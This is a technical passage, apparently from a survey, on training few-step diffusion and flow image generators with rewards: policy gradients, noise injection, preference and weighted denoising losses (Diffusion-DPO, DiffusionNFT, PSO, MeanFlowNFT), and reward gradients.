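Reinforcement learning needs exploration because it learns by comparing the rewards of different outcomes. Jia and colleagues showed how little exploration a fast generator allows by fixing the starting noise and the prompt, "astronaut riding a horse", and generating pictures with SSD-1B, a smaller model distilled from SDXL, and with an LCM made from it. The fewer times the sampler added noise, the more the pictures resembled one another. A one-step generator would produce the same picture every time from the same starting noise and prompt.

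But DDPO draws new starting noise for every picture, and Jia and colleagues do the same in their own formal description of the task. If a trainer generates 24 pictures for a prompt, each starts from different noise, so even a one-step generator produces 24 different pictures whose rewards can be compared.

The remaining problem is credit assignment. The weights don't affect the starting noise, so a policy gradient cannot make a favorable starting noise more likely. If an image scores well because of its starting noise, the update still reinforces whatever noise $\epsilon'$ the sampler added later. These errors cancel on average, but they increase the variance of each gradient estimate.

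The earlier example of a policy that draws $d$ numbers shows by how much. There the reward was the sum of the numbers, and the estimated slope for one of them had variance $d+1$. Suppose the score also contains a contribution $S$ from the starting noise, independent of the other numbers, with mean 0 and variance $V$. The estimate becomes

$$g_i = \epsilon_i \Big( S + \sum_{j=1}^{d} \epsilon_j \Big),$$

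which still averages 1 but has variance $d + 1 + V$. If the starting noise accounts for 90% of the variation in scores, then $V = 9d$, and the trainer needs about ten times as many pictures to reach the same precision. Subtracting the mean score for the prompt does not help, because $S$ differs from picture to picture.

One remedy is to give all pictures in a group the same starting noise. Every difference in score then comes from $\epsilon'$, which the policy gradient can use. But this brings back the situation Jia and colleagues describe, in which the pictures are very similar. A spelling check may then give them all the same score, leaving nothing to learn from. With a one-step generator, the pictures would be identical.

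With more than two steps, pictures can share some of the noise and still vary. For each group of pictures, Huang and colleagues randomly picked two of the three noisy steps in their four-step sampler. They drew separate noise for each picture in those two steps, used the same noise for all pictures in the third, and trained only the two chosen steps. Compared with separate noise at every step, this raised PickScore from 23.31 to 23.45 and HPSv2 from 0.327 to 0.346. The gain was smaller when they picked only one step. A two-step sampler has only one noisy step, so it can't share noise in some steps and vary it in others.

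Methods that do not rely on action probabilities can still use the variety that comes from the starting noise. For example, the surrogate reward that Jia and colleagues propose learns from comparisons between pictures for the same prompt, regardless of which noise made the pictures differ.

### How steep the second call is

The third argument concerns the function that the second call computes. If it is steep, two nearly identical noisy latents can lead to clearly different pictures and scores. Jia and colleagues measured this on their LCM in four stages:

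1. They took a prompt and a starting noise, ran the first call, and added noise up to a chosen level $t$ to get a latent $z$.
2. They made a close neighbour, $z' = \sqrt{1-\kappa^2}\, z + \kappa n$, with $\kappa = 0.01$ and $n$ a new Gaussian noise sample.
3. They ran the second call on both latents, decoded the results and scored the two pictures.
4. They divided the difference between the scores by the distance between $z$ and $z'$.

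The average of this ratio over 1,000 pairs of prompt and starting noise,

$$L(t) = \mathbb{E}\left[ \frac{\big|\, r(f_\theta(z, t, c), c) - r(f_\theta(z', t, c), c) \,\big|}{\|z - z'\|} \right],$$

is an estimate of the local Lipschitz constant, the usual mathematical measure of steepness. For the latents of SDXL at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, the perturbation is a shift of about 2.6 in an array whose overall length is about 256, or 1%.

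The team repeated the measurement at noise levels 20, 50, 100, 200 and 500 on a scale of 1,000, using two scores. One was ImageReward. The other ignored the prompt and measured how much a picture changed when the encoder compressed it and the decoder restored it, a rough sign of how natural the picture is. With both scores, the measured steepness grew with the noise level. The standard two-step sampler makes its second call at level 500, where SDXL's noise schedule gives the image a weight of about 0.53 and the noise 0.85, compared with 0.99 and 0.13 at level 20. The call at level 500 has to fill in far more of the picture from a weaker signal, so small changes in that signal plausibly matter more.

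Jia and colleagues argue that a many-step sampler divides this steepness among its steps. That is true of each network call, but the score depends on the finished picture, and an early latent affects that picture through all the later steps. Consistency distillation trains the LCM to reproduce exactly this combined effect in one call, so an early latent in a 50-step sampler should influence the picture about as steeply as one in the LCM. The slow sampler's advantage is that it also gets a signal from its many later steps, where little noise remains and the path to the finished picture is much less steep, while the two-step sampler gets its only signal at a steep point.

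How much steepness harms a policy gradient is a separate matter. The method never uses the slope of the reward, and if every slope doubled, the signal and its random error would double together. The harm comes when the score rises and falls several times within the range of the added noise. Take a single number $x = \mu + \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ has standard deviation 1, and let the reward be $\sin(kx)$. A larger $k$ makes the reward steeper and makes it go up and down more often. At $\mu = 0$, the gradient of the average reward is

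$$\frac{d}{d\mu}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\sin(kx)\big] = k\, e^{-k^2/2} .$$

For $k = 1$ the gradient is 0.61 and a one-sample estimate of it has a standard deviation of 0.58, so the two are about equal. For $k = 2$ the gradient is 0.27 and the standard deviation is 0.66, and six samples must be averaged to bring the error down to the size of the gradient. For $k = 4$ the gradient is only 0.0013 and the standard deviation is 0.71, so the same reduction takes about 280,000 samples. The gradient is this small because the ups and downs in the reward cancel, leaving almost no average trend for the policy gradient to follow.

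The measured ratio shows that the second call is steep near the point where the sampler uses it. But a 1% perturbation is tiny compared with the noise that the two-step sampler adds, so the ratio does not show whether the score climbs steadily or fluctuates. Determining whether this steepness ruins the policy gradient would require a measurement over larger distances.

### Consistency models as policies

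Before this analysis, Oertell, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had applied DDPO's version of PPO to consistency models in *RL for Consistency Models*, and called the method RLCM. They defined the action as the network's prediction plus the noise that the sampler adds, which makes the policy a Gaussian whose mean comes from the network and whose spread comes from the noise schedule. The last network call adds no noise and only produces the image to be scored. They also tried treating the deterministic prediction itself as the action, but found this unstable.

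Oertell and colleagues compared RLCM with DDPO on DDPO's four tasks, using the fine-tuned Stable Diffusion model Dreamshaper v7 and its LCM version. RLCM reached higher rewards for the same number of scored images on the two file-size tasks and the aesthetic task. On the prompt-matching task, the LCM started behind the slower model but caught up during training. RLCM also needed less computing time, up to 17 times less on the aesthetic task, partly because it generated each image in about a quarter of the time.

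These successes came at step counts where most steps still give a training signal. RLCM trained with 8 steps for the file-size and aesthetic tasks and 16 for prompt matching, although the finished models could make good images in as few as two. On the aesthetic task, more steps allowed a higher reward. RLCM also had no penalty for moving away from the original model, and the trained generators put different animals in front of very similar backgrounds.

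Jia and colleagues later ran RLCM at two steps. To keep training stable, they cut the learning rate to a tenth, added the distillation loss as a regularizer and used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the original weights. RLCM raised the ImageReward score from 0.78 to 0.83, while their own surrogate method reached 1.00. RLCM was unstable on two non-differentiable rewards. The comparison comes from a team with a competing method and does not separate the effects of the three obstacles. Its results do agree with the trend Oertell and colleagues saw when they reduced the number of steps.

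### Adding noise to few-step samplers

An LCM is convenient for policy gradients because its normal sampler already adds noise between model calls. Many other fast generators move between noise levels deterministically, so a trainer has to add randomness before a policy gradient has any probabilities to adjust. Flow-GRPO's method of adding randomness does not carry over to these generators because it relies on short steps to balance the noise it removes against the noise it adds.

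The error is easy to calculate if the network's predictions are perfect. With Flow-GRPO's usual setting of $a = 0.7$, a step from noise level 0.5 to 0.48, as in a 50-step sampler, leaves noise with a standard deviation of 0.4805 instead of 0.48. A step from 0.5 to 0.25, as in a four-step sampler, leaves 0.37 instead of 0.25. The next call receives a latent with about 50% more noise than the network was trained to handle at that level. *Coefficients-Preserving Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Flow Matching* (2025) compares the intended and actual noise levels of Flow-GRPO and its relative DanceGRPO at 1,000, 16 and 4 steps, and proposes a sampler that keeps the level correct for steps of any length.

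This coefficient-preserving sampler splits the latent into the network's estimate of the clean image, $\hat{x}_0$, and its estimate of the noise, $\hat{\epsilon}$. It then recombines them at the lower level $s$ and replaces part of the old noise:

$$x_s = (1-s)\,\hat{x}_0 + s\cos\!\Big(\frac{\eta\pi}{2}\Big)\,\hat{\epsilon} + s\sin\!\Big(\frac{\eta\pi}{2}\Big)\,\epsilon .$$

The squares of the sine and cosine sum to 1, so the total noise is $s$ for every $\eta$. At $\eta = 0$ the sampler is deterministic, and at $\eta = 1$ it replaces all the noise, as an LCM does. Huang and colleagues used $\eta = 0.9$ in their four-step generators, so about 98% of the noise variance is fresh at each noisy step.

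Average-velocity models need a further change because the noise estimate in Flow-GRPO's formula is correct only for the velocity at one point on the path, and these networks mostly predict an average over a long interval. When Lin and colleagues substituted the average velocity directly, the best score on a held-out benchmark was lower than with a version of the method adapted to such models.

Li, Zhang and Zhu (2026), in *Flow-Map GRPO*, show that adding suitable Gaussian noise to the result of a long jump cannot be exact in general. In a sampler with many small random steps, early noise moves the latent to a place where the velocity is different, and that changes the rest of the path. Over a long interval these effects can add up to a spread that is not Gaussian. Their sampler avoids the problem by making the deterministic jump to level $s$ first. From there it moves slightly further towards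 the clean image and then returns to level $s$ with fresh noise. If $y$ is the latent after the jump and $h$ the length of the extra move, the result is approximately

$$x_s = y - \frac{h\lambda^2}{1-s}\big[\, y + (1-s)\,v_\theta(y, s) \,\big] + \lambda\sqrt{\frac{2hs}{1-s}}\;\epsilon .$$

As in Flow-GRPO's formula, the expression in square brackets is the network's estimate of the noise. Because $h$ is only 1% of the jump, the removed and added noise nearly balance even when the jump is long. The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the noise. The velocity $v_\theta(y, s)$ comes from running the same network with an interval of length zero, which requires one more call per noisy step. For models that predict the clean image directly, Li and colleagues fully re-noise between calls, as in RLCM.

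To test whether the balance matters, they trained a small average-velocity model on 100 ImageNet classes, with a reward for resembling real pictures of the class. They then measured FID (lower is better) using the ordinary deterministic sampler with five steps.

| Sampler during training | FID |
|---|---|
| No reward fine-tuning | 25.4 |
| Noise removed and added in balance | 16.7 |
| Noise removed, but the same amount added at every step | 32.7 |
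| Noise added on the correct schedule, none removed | 70.1 |
| Same amount added at every step, none removed | 49.3 |

Only the balanced version improved the generator, and each of the others made it worse. The result was similar for a consistency model, where training with its usual noise lowered FID from 25.7 to 15.7, while adding a constant amount of noise raised it to 42.2. A policy needs both a probability that the trainer can calculate and noisy latents that match the noise levels on which the network was trained.

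Li and colleagues fine-tuned two fast versions of the text-to-image model FLUX.1-lite, using five sampling steps and groups of 24 images. The first four steps were noisy, while the last was deterministic and left out of the probability ratio. Text-rendering accuracy rose from 0.35 to 0.85 for the average-velocity version and from 0.49 to 0.89 for the consistency version. Policy gradients can therefore work well on a distilled generator at five steps, even though the last step still has no training signal of its own.

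### Noisy training and deterministic use

Adding noise creates a gap between training and use. The reward scores pictures from the noisy sampler, while people who use an average-velocity model normally run it without added noise. Li and colleagues compared the samplers on the average-velocity version of FLUX.1-lite before any reward fine-tuning, again at five steps:

| Sampler | Text accuracy | PickScore | Image quality (DeQA) |
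|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 0.35 | 20.98 | 4.17 |
| Small detour with balanced noise | 0.44 | 20.72 | 3.03 |
| Full re-noising | 0.21 | 17.51 | 2.68 |

The balanced sampler slightly improves the lettering but clearly lowers image quality. Full re-noising, which suits a consistency model, makes both worse. During training, the reward is therefore computed on worse images than the ones users will get.

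This switch does not have to ruin training, just as Flow-GRPO could learn from rough 10-step pictures. Text accuracy rose from 0.35 to 0.85 with the deterministic sampler, so the improvement carried over. Sheng and colleagues found the same for many-step models. The switch becomes harmful when the training noise is wrong, as the FID of 70.1 shows, probably because the network learns to correct for excess noise that the deterministic sampler never adds.

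Another experiment by Li and colleagues fits this explanation. They moved the latent halfway from its target level to the clean image, then added ordinary Gaussian noise to return it to that level. The latent at the halfway point still contains some of its original noise, so adding independent noise does not give the right distribution. The training images were grainy and had malformed letters. After 1,000 updates, text accuracy with the deterministic sampler had risen only from 0.35 to 0.37, and all five general quality scores had fallen.

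A consistency model adds noise in normal use as well as in training, so it avoids the gap between noisy and deterministic sampling. The number of steps can still differ between training and use. Li and colleagues trained a consistency model for text rendering at five steps, then tested it at other step counts. At 16 steps, the training raised text accuracy from 0.66 to 0.90 and improved four of the five general quality scores. At three steps, the fewest they tested, it still raised text accuracy from 0.34 to 0.76, but all five quality scores fell, with ImageReward dropping from 0.56 to 0.10. Each result comes from a single training run.

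## Preference losses and weighted denoising losses

Policy gradients need a noisy sampler because they work by changing the probability of each sampling step. Another family of methods trains only on the finished images. The trainer generates and scores images, adds fresh noise to them, and trains the network to remove it, using the ordinary denoising loss with weights that depend on the scores. These methods work with any sampler, including a deterministic one, and they also train the last network call because training covers all noise levels. But the denoising loss favours averaged predictions, and a few-step generator needs sharp ones.

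### Diffusion-DPO

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) comes from the training of language models. It fits a model directly to pairs of outputs in which people preferred one to the other, without training a reward model first. Lee, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *FestDPO*, derive it from the optimum of the KL-penalised objective, $p^*(x \mid c) = p_{\text{ref}}(x \mid c)\, e^{r(x,c)/\beta} / Z(c)$, where $Z(c)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

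$$r(x,c) = \beta \log \frac{p^*(x \mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x \mid c)} + \beta \log Z(c).$$

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $Z(c)$ cancels. With the trainable generator $p_\theta$ in place of $p^*$, the loss for a winning picture $x^w$ and a losing picture $x^l$ is

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left( \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(x^w \mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^w \mid c)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(x^l \mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^l \mid c)} \right).$$

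The preference loss for a generator is the loss for training a preference model, except that a picture's score is now the generator's own log-probability relative to the original model. The trainer generates two pictures for a prompt and labels the one with the higher reward as the winner, so the reward doesn't need to be differentiable.

A diffusion model cannot compute $p_\theta(x \mid c)$. Diffusion-DPO, which Wallace and colleagues introduced in 2023, replaces it in four steps:

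1. It considers the whole path of $K$ latents that ends at the picture. The log-probability of a path is a sum over its steps.
2. It moves the average over steps outside the function $-\log\sigma$. This function is convex, so by Jensen's inequality the result is an upper bound on the original loss, as *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) explains. The trainer can then work on one random step at a time.
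3. It obtains the noisy latents by adding noise to the finished picture, which is much cheaper than working out which path led to it. A variant called D3PO instead uses latents from the model's own sampling path, according to the survey *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024).
4. Each step is Gaussian, so its log-probability becomes a squared denoising error.

Write $D_\theta(x) = \|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)\|^2$ for the error of the trained network on a noised picture and $D_{\text{ref}}(x)$ for that of the original network. The loss, in the form that *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) uses, is

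$$L = -\log\sigma(-B\,m), \qquad m = \big[D_\theta(x^w) - D_{\text{ref}}(x^w)\big] - \big[D_\theta(x^l) - D_{\text{ref}}(x^l)\big],$$

where $B$ combines $\beta$, the number of steps and a weight for the noise level. Its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta L = B\,\sigma(B\,m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta D_\theta(x^w) - \nabla_\theta D_\theta(x^l)\big].$$

The update makes the network better at denoising the winner and worse at denoising the loser, with equal weight. The factor $\sigma(Bm)$ is 0.5 at the start, when the two networks are identical. Once the network separates the pair well, with $Bm = -3$, the factor falls to 0.05 and the pair has little further effect.

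The loss depends only on the gap between the two errors. Suppose both start at 0.10, and an update raises the winner's error to 0.12 and the loser's to 0.15. Then $m = -0.03$ and the loss has fallen, although the network now denoises both pictures less accurately. *Diffusion-SDPO* (2025) reports that this happens in practice when training penalises the loser too strongly. In a toy example from *Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026), the samples lie on a curved surface, and training with DPO moves many of them off it.

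### One loss with different weights

Diffusion-DPO applies the ordinary denoising loss with a positive weight for the preferred picture in a pair and a negative weight for the other. Several later methods do the same with larger groups of pictures and differ mainly in how they turn scores into weights.

**Reward-weighted regression**, the oldest of these methods, fits the generator to the optimum $p^*$ by maximum likelihood. Pictures from the original model follow $p_{\text{ref}}$, so each one gets a weight proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, and the denoising error again replaces the log-probability. All weights are positive, so the network learns to reproduce even the worst picture, though less strongly than the others.

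**Advantage-weighted matching** (AWM) uses the group advantage $A$ as the weight, so pictures that score below the group's mean get a negative weight. Lin and colleagues justify this by noting that, with suitable weights for the noise levels, the negative denoising error is a lower bound on the picture's log-probability, up to a constant. Multiplying it by $A$ gives a policy gradient for the finished picture that needs no step probabilities. A negative weight makes the loss fall without limit as the error grows, so AWM adds a penalty on the distance between the velocities predicted by the network and by the copy that generated the pictures.

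**Direct group preference optimisation** (DGPO, 2025) extends the pairwise loss of Diffusion-DPO to a group. It replaces $m$ with

$$M = \sum_i A_i \big[ D_\theta(x_i) - D_{\text{ref}}(x_i) \big].$$

The advantages in a group add up to zero, so $Z(c)$ cancels as it does for a pair. The gradient is the AWM gradient multiplied by $B\,\sigma(BM)$, a factor that shrinks once the network separates the good pictures from the bad ones.

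**DiffusionNFT** (2025) avoids losses that can fall without limit. It converts the advantage into a number between 0 and 1, $\hat r = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,\text{clip}(A, -1, 1)$, which it treats as the probability that the picture is good. It then mixes the velocity $v_\theta$ of the trained network with the velocity $v_{\text{old}}$ of a slowly updated copy in two ways:

$$v^+ = (1-\beta)\,v_{\text{old}} + \beta\, v_\theta, \qquad v^- = (1+\beta)\,v_{\text{old}} - \beta\, v_\theta .$$

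Here $\beta$ is a mixing constant and no longer the strength of the KL penalty. If $v_\theta$ moves away from $v_{\text{old}}$ in some direction, $v^+$ moves the same way and $v^-$ the opposite way. With $v_{\text{cond}} = \epsilon - \hat x$, the velocity from the generated picture $\hat x$ to the added noise, the loss is

$$L_{\text{NFT}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[ \hat r\, \|v^+ - v_{\text{cond}}\|^2 + (1-\hat r)\, \|v^- - v_{\text{cond}}\|^2 \Big].$$

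Multiplying out the squares shows what the update does. Apart from a constant factor, the gradient with respect to $v_\theta$ is

$$\beta\,(v_\theta - v_{\text{old}}) - (2\hat r - 1)(v_{\text{cond}} - v_{\text{old}}).$$

The first part pulls the network back towards the old copy, and the second moves it towards good pictures and away from bad ones. The coefficients of the squared terms in $v_\theta$ always add up to a positive number, so the loss has a minimum even when $\hat r = 0$. Lin and colleagues show that the gradients of AWM, DiffusionNFT and several other methods can be split into a term that pulls towards a reference and a term that depends on the reward.

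The earlier example of four "OPEN" signs, with scores of 1, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.5, shows how the weights differ. The table gives the weights at the start of training, without constant factors.

| Method | Score 1 | Score 0.75 (two pictures) | Score 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-weighted regression, $\beta = 0.25$ | 2.14 | 0.79 | 0.29 |
| Diffusion-DPO, best against worst | 0.5 | not used | −0.5 |
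| AWM | 1.41 | 0 | −1.41 |
| DGPO | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 |
| DiffusionNFT | 1 | 0 | −1 |

These losses can work very well on many-step models. In *MeanFlowNFT*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a DiffusionNFT version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with 40 steps and no guidance. Its text-rendering accuracy was 0.91, compared with 0.14 for the original model without guidance and 0.54 with it.

### Why the loss blurs few-step output

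Predicting the average minimises squared error, which is also why a single step from pure noise gives a blur. Suppose a pixel is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A guess of 1 has a squared error of 0 half the time and 1 otherwise, for an average of 0.5. A guess of 0.5 always has an error of 0.25, so the best prediction is a grey that never occurs in the data.

A many-step sampler corrects this average over its later steps. In the flow-matching schedule, suppose the pixel's true value is 1 and the noise on it is zero. At noise level 0.5, the best prediction from this pixel alone is 0.62. At level 0.25 it is 0.99, and at 0.02, where a 50-step sampler makes its last model call, it is practically 1. A two-step sampler makes its last call at about 0.5, so it can't correct the result afterward. In a real picture, neighbouring pixels help determine large shapes, but much of the fine texture is still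 uncertain at that level.

Distillation teaches the network to choose one sharp picture over the average, and the denoising loss undoes this. Let $\hat x_\theta$ be the network's clean prediction for a noisy input $x_t$, and let $\bar x$ be the average of all generated pictures $\hat x$ that could lie behind that input. If each picture has weight $w$, the loss moves the prediction in the direction

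$$\mathbb{E}\big[w\,(\hat x - \hat x_\theta) \mid x_t\big] = \text{Cov}(w, \hat x \mid x_t) + \mathbb{E}[w \mid x_t]\,(\bar x - \hat x_\theta).$$

The covariance is the useful term because it points towards features that appear more often in high-scoring pictures. In an ordinary diffusion model, $\hat x_\theta$ is close to $\bar x$, so the last term is near zero. In a few-step generator, $\hat x_\theta$ is sharp while $\bar x$ is a blurred average, and the last term pulls the prediction towards that average whenever the mean weight is positive.

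With reward-weighted regression, the mean weight is always positive, so the loss blurs the output even if every picture gets the same score. Signed weights avoid this because they are all zero when the scores are equal. They add up to zero over a group, but not for each noisy input. An input that still shows the layout of a good picture has a positive mean weight, so the loss blurs the pictures that the reward favours. For inputs with a negative mean weight, the loss pushes the prediction away from the average, which can exaggerate contrast and detail.

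Miao, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Timestep-Distilled Diffusion Model Using Pairwise Sample Optimization*, show blurred pictures from distilled models they fine-tuned with the plain denoising loss. They also measured the damage in a task without a reward, in which a generator learns to draw a particular object from about five photographs. With the plain loss, four-step SDXL-Turbo scored 0.15 for likeness to the object on a standard image-similarity measure, while 50-step SDXL scored 0.61. Luo, Hu and colleagues found that training the few-step generator TDM directly with a reinforcement learning loss had the same effect.

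Jia and colleagues attribute the blur to the steepness of the distilled network, which the denoising loss does not account for. This fits the averaging argument. Where a slight change in the noisy input produces a clearly different picture, the input is compatible with many pictures, and their average is far from any one of them.

### Pairwise Sample Optimization

One workaround is to fine-tune the slow teacher and then distil it again. This takes thousands of processor hours for SDXL, whereas teaching a model a new object takes 15 minutes, according to Miao and colleagues. Their alternative, Pairwise Sample Optimization (PSO), trains the distilled model directly with a preference loss.

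PSO starts from the DPO loss and uses the original distilled model as the reference. The loss sums only over the few noise levels $t_N, \dots, t_2$ at which the sampler adds noise after calling the model. The last call, at $t_1$, is deterministic, so the sum omits it, as a policy gradient does.

The offline version uses ready-made pairs of pictures and adds noise to them:

$$L_{\text{offline}} = -\log\sigma\Big(-\beta \sum_{n=2}^{N} m_n\Big),$$

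where $m_n$ is the quantity $m$ from Diffusion-DPO at level $t_n$. This is close to Diffusion-DPO, restricted to the noise levels that the fast sampler uses. It still contains the pull towards the average, but the winner's pull and the loser's push partly cancel. They cancel best when the two pictures are similar in quality and style to what the generator already produces.

The online version generates two pictures for each prompt, lets a reward pick the winner, and keeps the latents from both sampling paths. It replaces the denoising error with the error of the step that the sampler took:

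$$E_\theta(x_{t_n}) = \frac{\|x_{t_{n-1}} - \mu_\theta(x_{t_n}, t_n, c)\|^2}{2\sigma_{t_n}^2} .$$

Here $\mu_\theta$ is the network's clean prediction, scaled to the next noise level. The sampler produced $x_{t_{n-1}}$ by adding noise to such a prediction, so the average of all possible next latents is the sharp prediction, and the loss no longer pulls the network towards a blurred average. But the loss depends on step probabilities again and needs a sampler that adds noise. It is in effect a policy gradient for groups of two, with the reference model built in.

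A third version, for adapting a generator to a new style, uses the denoising error for the target pictures and the step error for pictures from the current model. To teach a generator an object from photographs, Miao and colleagues dropped the reference model from the offline loss and added a loss that preserves the generator's existing abilities. This raised the likeness score of four-step SDXL-Turbo from 0.15 to 0.59, close to the score of 50-step SDXL.

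The main experiments used three distilled versions of SDXL. Offline training used about 850,000 pairs from Pick-a-Pic, the dataset of user choices on which PickScore was trained. Online training used 4,000 Pick-a-Pic prompts, and PickScore scores determined the winners. All models were trained with four steps. The table gives average scores on 500 test prompts, with ImageReward as a held-out metric.

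| Model and steps in the test | PickScore before | Offline | Online | ImageReward before | Offline | Online |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL-DMD2, 4 steps | 22.35 | 22.46 | 22.73 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| SDXL-Turbo, 4 steps | 22.22 | 22.40 | 22.71 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| SDXL-Turbo, 1 step | 22.29 | 22.40 | 22.62 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| SDXL-LCM, 4 steps | 21.91 | 22.40 | 22.64 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.83 |

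The online version does better, most clearly on PickScore, which was also its training reward. The four-step SDXL-DMD2 scores higher on PickScore than 50-step SDXL trained with Diffusion-DPO (22.60), but slightly lower on ImageReward (0.98 against 1.01). The gains at one step are smaller and come from training the same network at four steps, since PSO provides no signal for a one-step generator. Jia and colleagues later tested PSO at two steps and found it ineffective.

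Some distillation methods store their changes as a small add-on to the SDXL weights. As a shortcut, Miao and colleagues also attached such add-ons to the version of SDXL trained with Diffusion-DPO. With the consistency-distillation add-on, this version had a PickScore of 22.32, compared with 21.85 for plain SDXL with the same add-on. With the distribution-matching add-on, it scored 22.20, below the 22.35 of the untuned distilled model.

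To keep a four-step generator stable, *Flash-DMD* (2025) trains it with the distillation loss and the preference loss together. It generates several candidates from the same noisy latent and ranks them with a preference model for noisy latents. It does this only at high noise levels, where the candidates differ most in layout and detail.

Lee and colleagues drop the denoising error altogether. They generate about a dozen pictures $x_1, \dots, x_N$ for a prompt and estimate how probable a given picture $y$ is from how close it lies to them:

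$$\hat p_\theta(y \mid c) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} k_h\big(\phi(y), \phi(x_n)\big).$$

The network $\phi$ maps images to feature vectors, and $k_h$ is a Gaussian function of distance. Putting these estimates into the DPO loss pulls the generated images towards the winner and away from the loser. The gradient runs through the generator, so it reaches the last call, and the method also works with one step. A dozen samples give only a rough probability estimate, but using 8 or 24 instead hardly changed the scores.

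In a study on 80 prompts, people rated SDXL-Turbo at 3.68 for following the prompt and 3.15 for looks. Offline PSO raised these scores to 3.77 and 3.29, and the new method raised them to 4.20 and 3.86. Lee and colleagues ran both methods themselves and did not test online PSO, the stronger version.

### Correcting for the average velocity

Average-velocity models have the same problem in another form. DiffusionNFT compares the network's output with $v_{\text{cond}}$, whose average over all compatible pictures is the velocity $v$ at one point on the path. The network outputs the average velocity $u$ over an interval. With $s$ for the lower noise level, the identity from average-velocity training, solved for $v$, is

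$$v(x_t, t) = u(x_t, t, s) + (t-s)\,\frac{d}{dt}\,u(x_t, t, s),$$

where the derivative follows the path. If the path is straight, $u$ does not change along it and the two velocities agree.

A one-dimensional example shows how much the average velocity can differ from the velocity at a point. Suppose the data and the noise both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The path that starts at a noise value of 1 falls to 0.71 halfway and rises again to 1. Its average velocity is 0, so the correct one-step jump stays at 1. The velocity at the starting point is 1, and a jump with that velocity lands on 0, the mean of the data. A network trained to output the velocity at a point would therefore produce this blurred average in one step. The derivative of $u$ at the start is 1, so the identity gives $0 + 1 \times 1 = 1$, which matches the velocity there.

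In DiffusionNFT the error enters through the difference $v_{\text{cond}} - v_{\text{old}}$. If the trainer simply puts the average velocity $u_{\text{old}}$ in the place of $v_{\text{old}}$, the update contains the unwanted term $\mathbb{E}[2\hat r - 1 \mid x_t]\,(v - u_{\text{old}})$, which is the pull towards the average again, written in velocities. MeanFlowNFT removes it in four steps:

1. Generate a picture with the normal few-step sampler, score it and compute $\hat r$.
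2. Add noise up to a random level $t$ and choose a lower level $s$.
3. Run the old copy of the network slightly above and slightly below level $t$, and divide the difference between the outputs by the gap. This estimates the derivative.
4. Add $(t-s)$ times the derivative to both $u_\theta$ and $u_{\text{old}}$, and use the results, $V_\theta$ and $V_{\text{old}}$, as the velocities in the DiffusionNFT loss.

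The sampler continues to use $u_\theta$, so generation is as fast as before.

Huang and colleagues tested four-step versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium without the correction. Plain DiffusionNFT was unstable on an average-velocity model, and the training reward collapsed early. Two generators trained by distribution matching also got worse on most measures. Training diverged within 400 updates for one of them, and its ImageReward fell from 1.03 to 0.15. Lin and colleagues found that plain substitution also did worse than a corrected loss for AWM and DiffusionNFT, as it had for Flow-GRPO.

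When Huang and colleagues estimated a separate derivative for each network in the correction, the reward rose briefly and then collapsed. The old copy's outputs stay close to the trained network's, but nothing keeps their derivatives close, and the gap between $V_\theta$ and $V_{\text{old}}$ grew by orders of magnitude. With a shared derivative, this gap is $u_\theta - u_{\text{old}}$. Training only on intervals of length zero, which need no correction, also failed, because it trains the velocity at a point and neglects the long jumps that the sampler makes.

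Huang and colleagues prove that the corrected loss improves the generator's average reward, but the proof assumes that the network reaches the exact optimum for every interval and that $\beta$ varies with the noisy input. Their experiments used a fixed $\beta$ of 0.1 and an approximate derivative from the old copy.

The identity does not help with generators that only learn to jump to a clean picture, such as those trained by distribution matching. For these, Lin and colleagues take the velocity from the "fake" model, which learns from the generator's own pictures and so predicts the average that the denoising loss requires.

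## Training on the reward's own gradient

The methods described so far use only the reward's value. Preference models such as PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward are differentiable, so training can also use their gradients directly.

### From the score back to the weights

Let $z$ be the finished latent, $D$ the decoder and $y = D(z)$ the picture in pixels. For a one-step generator, $z = f_\theta(\epsilon, 1, c)$, and the chain rule gives

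$$\nabla_\theta\, r = \left(\frac{\partial z}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top} \left(\frac{\partial D}{\partial z}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_y\, r(y, c).$$

The trainer computes the gradient backward from the reward. It backpropagates through the reward network to get the gradient for the pixels, then through the decoder to get the gradient for the latent, and finally through the generator to get the gradient for the generator's weights. It updates only those weights.

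For SDXL, the matrix $\partial D/\partial z$ would have about 206 billion entries, because 3.1 million pixel values each depend on 65,536 latent values. Backpropagation avoids building this matrix by multiplying the gradient by one layer's derivatives at a time, which takes only a few times as long as running the networks forward. But it needs the intermediate results of every layer it passes through, so memory use grows with the number of layers.

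A two-step generator adds one more link. Once the sampler has drawn the fresh noise $\epsilon'$, it is a constant like any other. With $g$ for the gradient of the score with respect to the final latent, the full gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\, r = \left(\frac{\partial f_\theta(x_\tau,\tau,c)}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top}\! g \;+\; \alpha_\tau \left(\frac{\partial f_\theta(\epsilon,1,c)}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top} \left(\frac{\partial f_\theta(x_\tau,\tau,c)}{\partial x_\tau}\right)^{\!\top}\! g .$$

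The left-hand term trains the second call with its input $x_\tau$ held fixed, and the right-hand term trains the first call through its effect on $x_\tau$. Neither term contains a probability, so the last call is the easiest to train here, whereas a policy gradient can't train it because it is deterministic and has no output probabilities to adjust.

### ReFL and DRaFT

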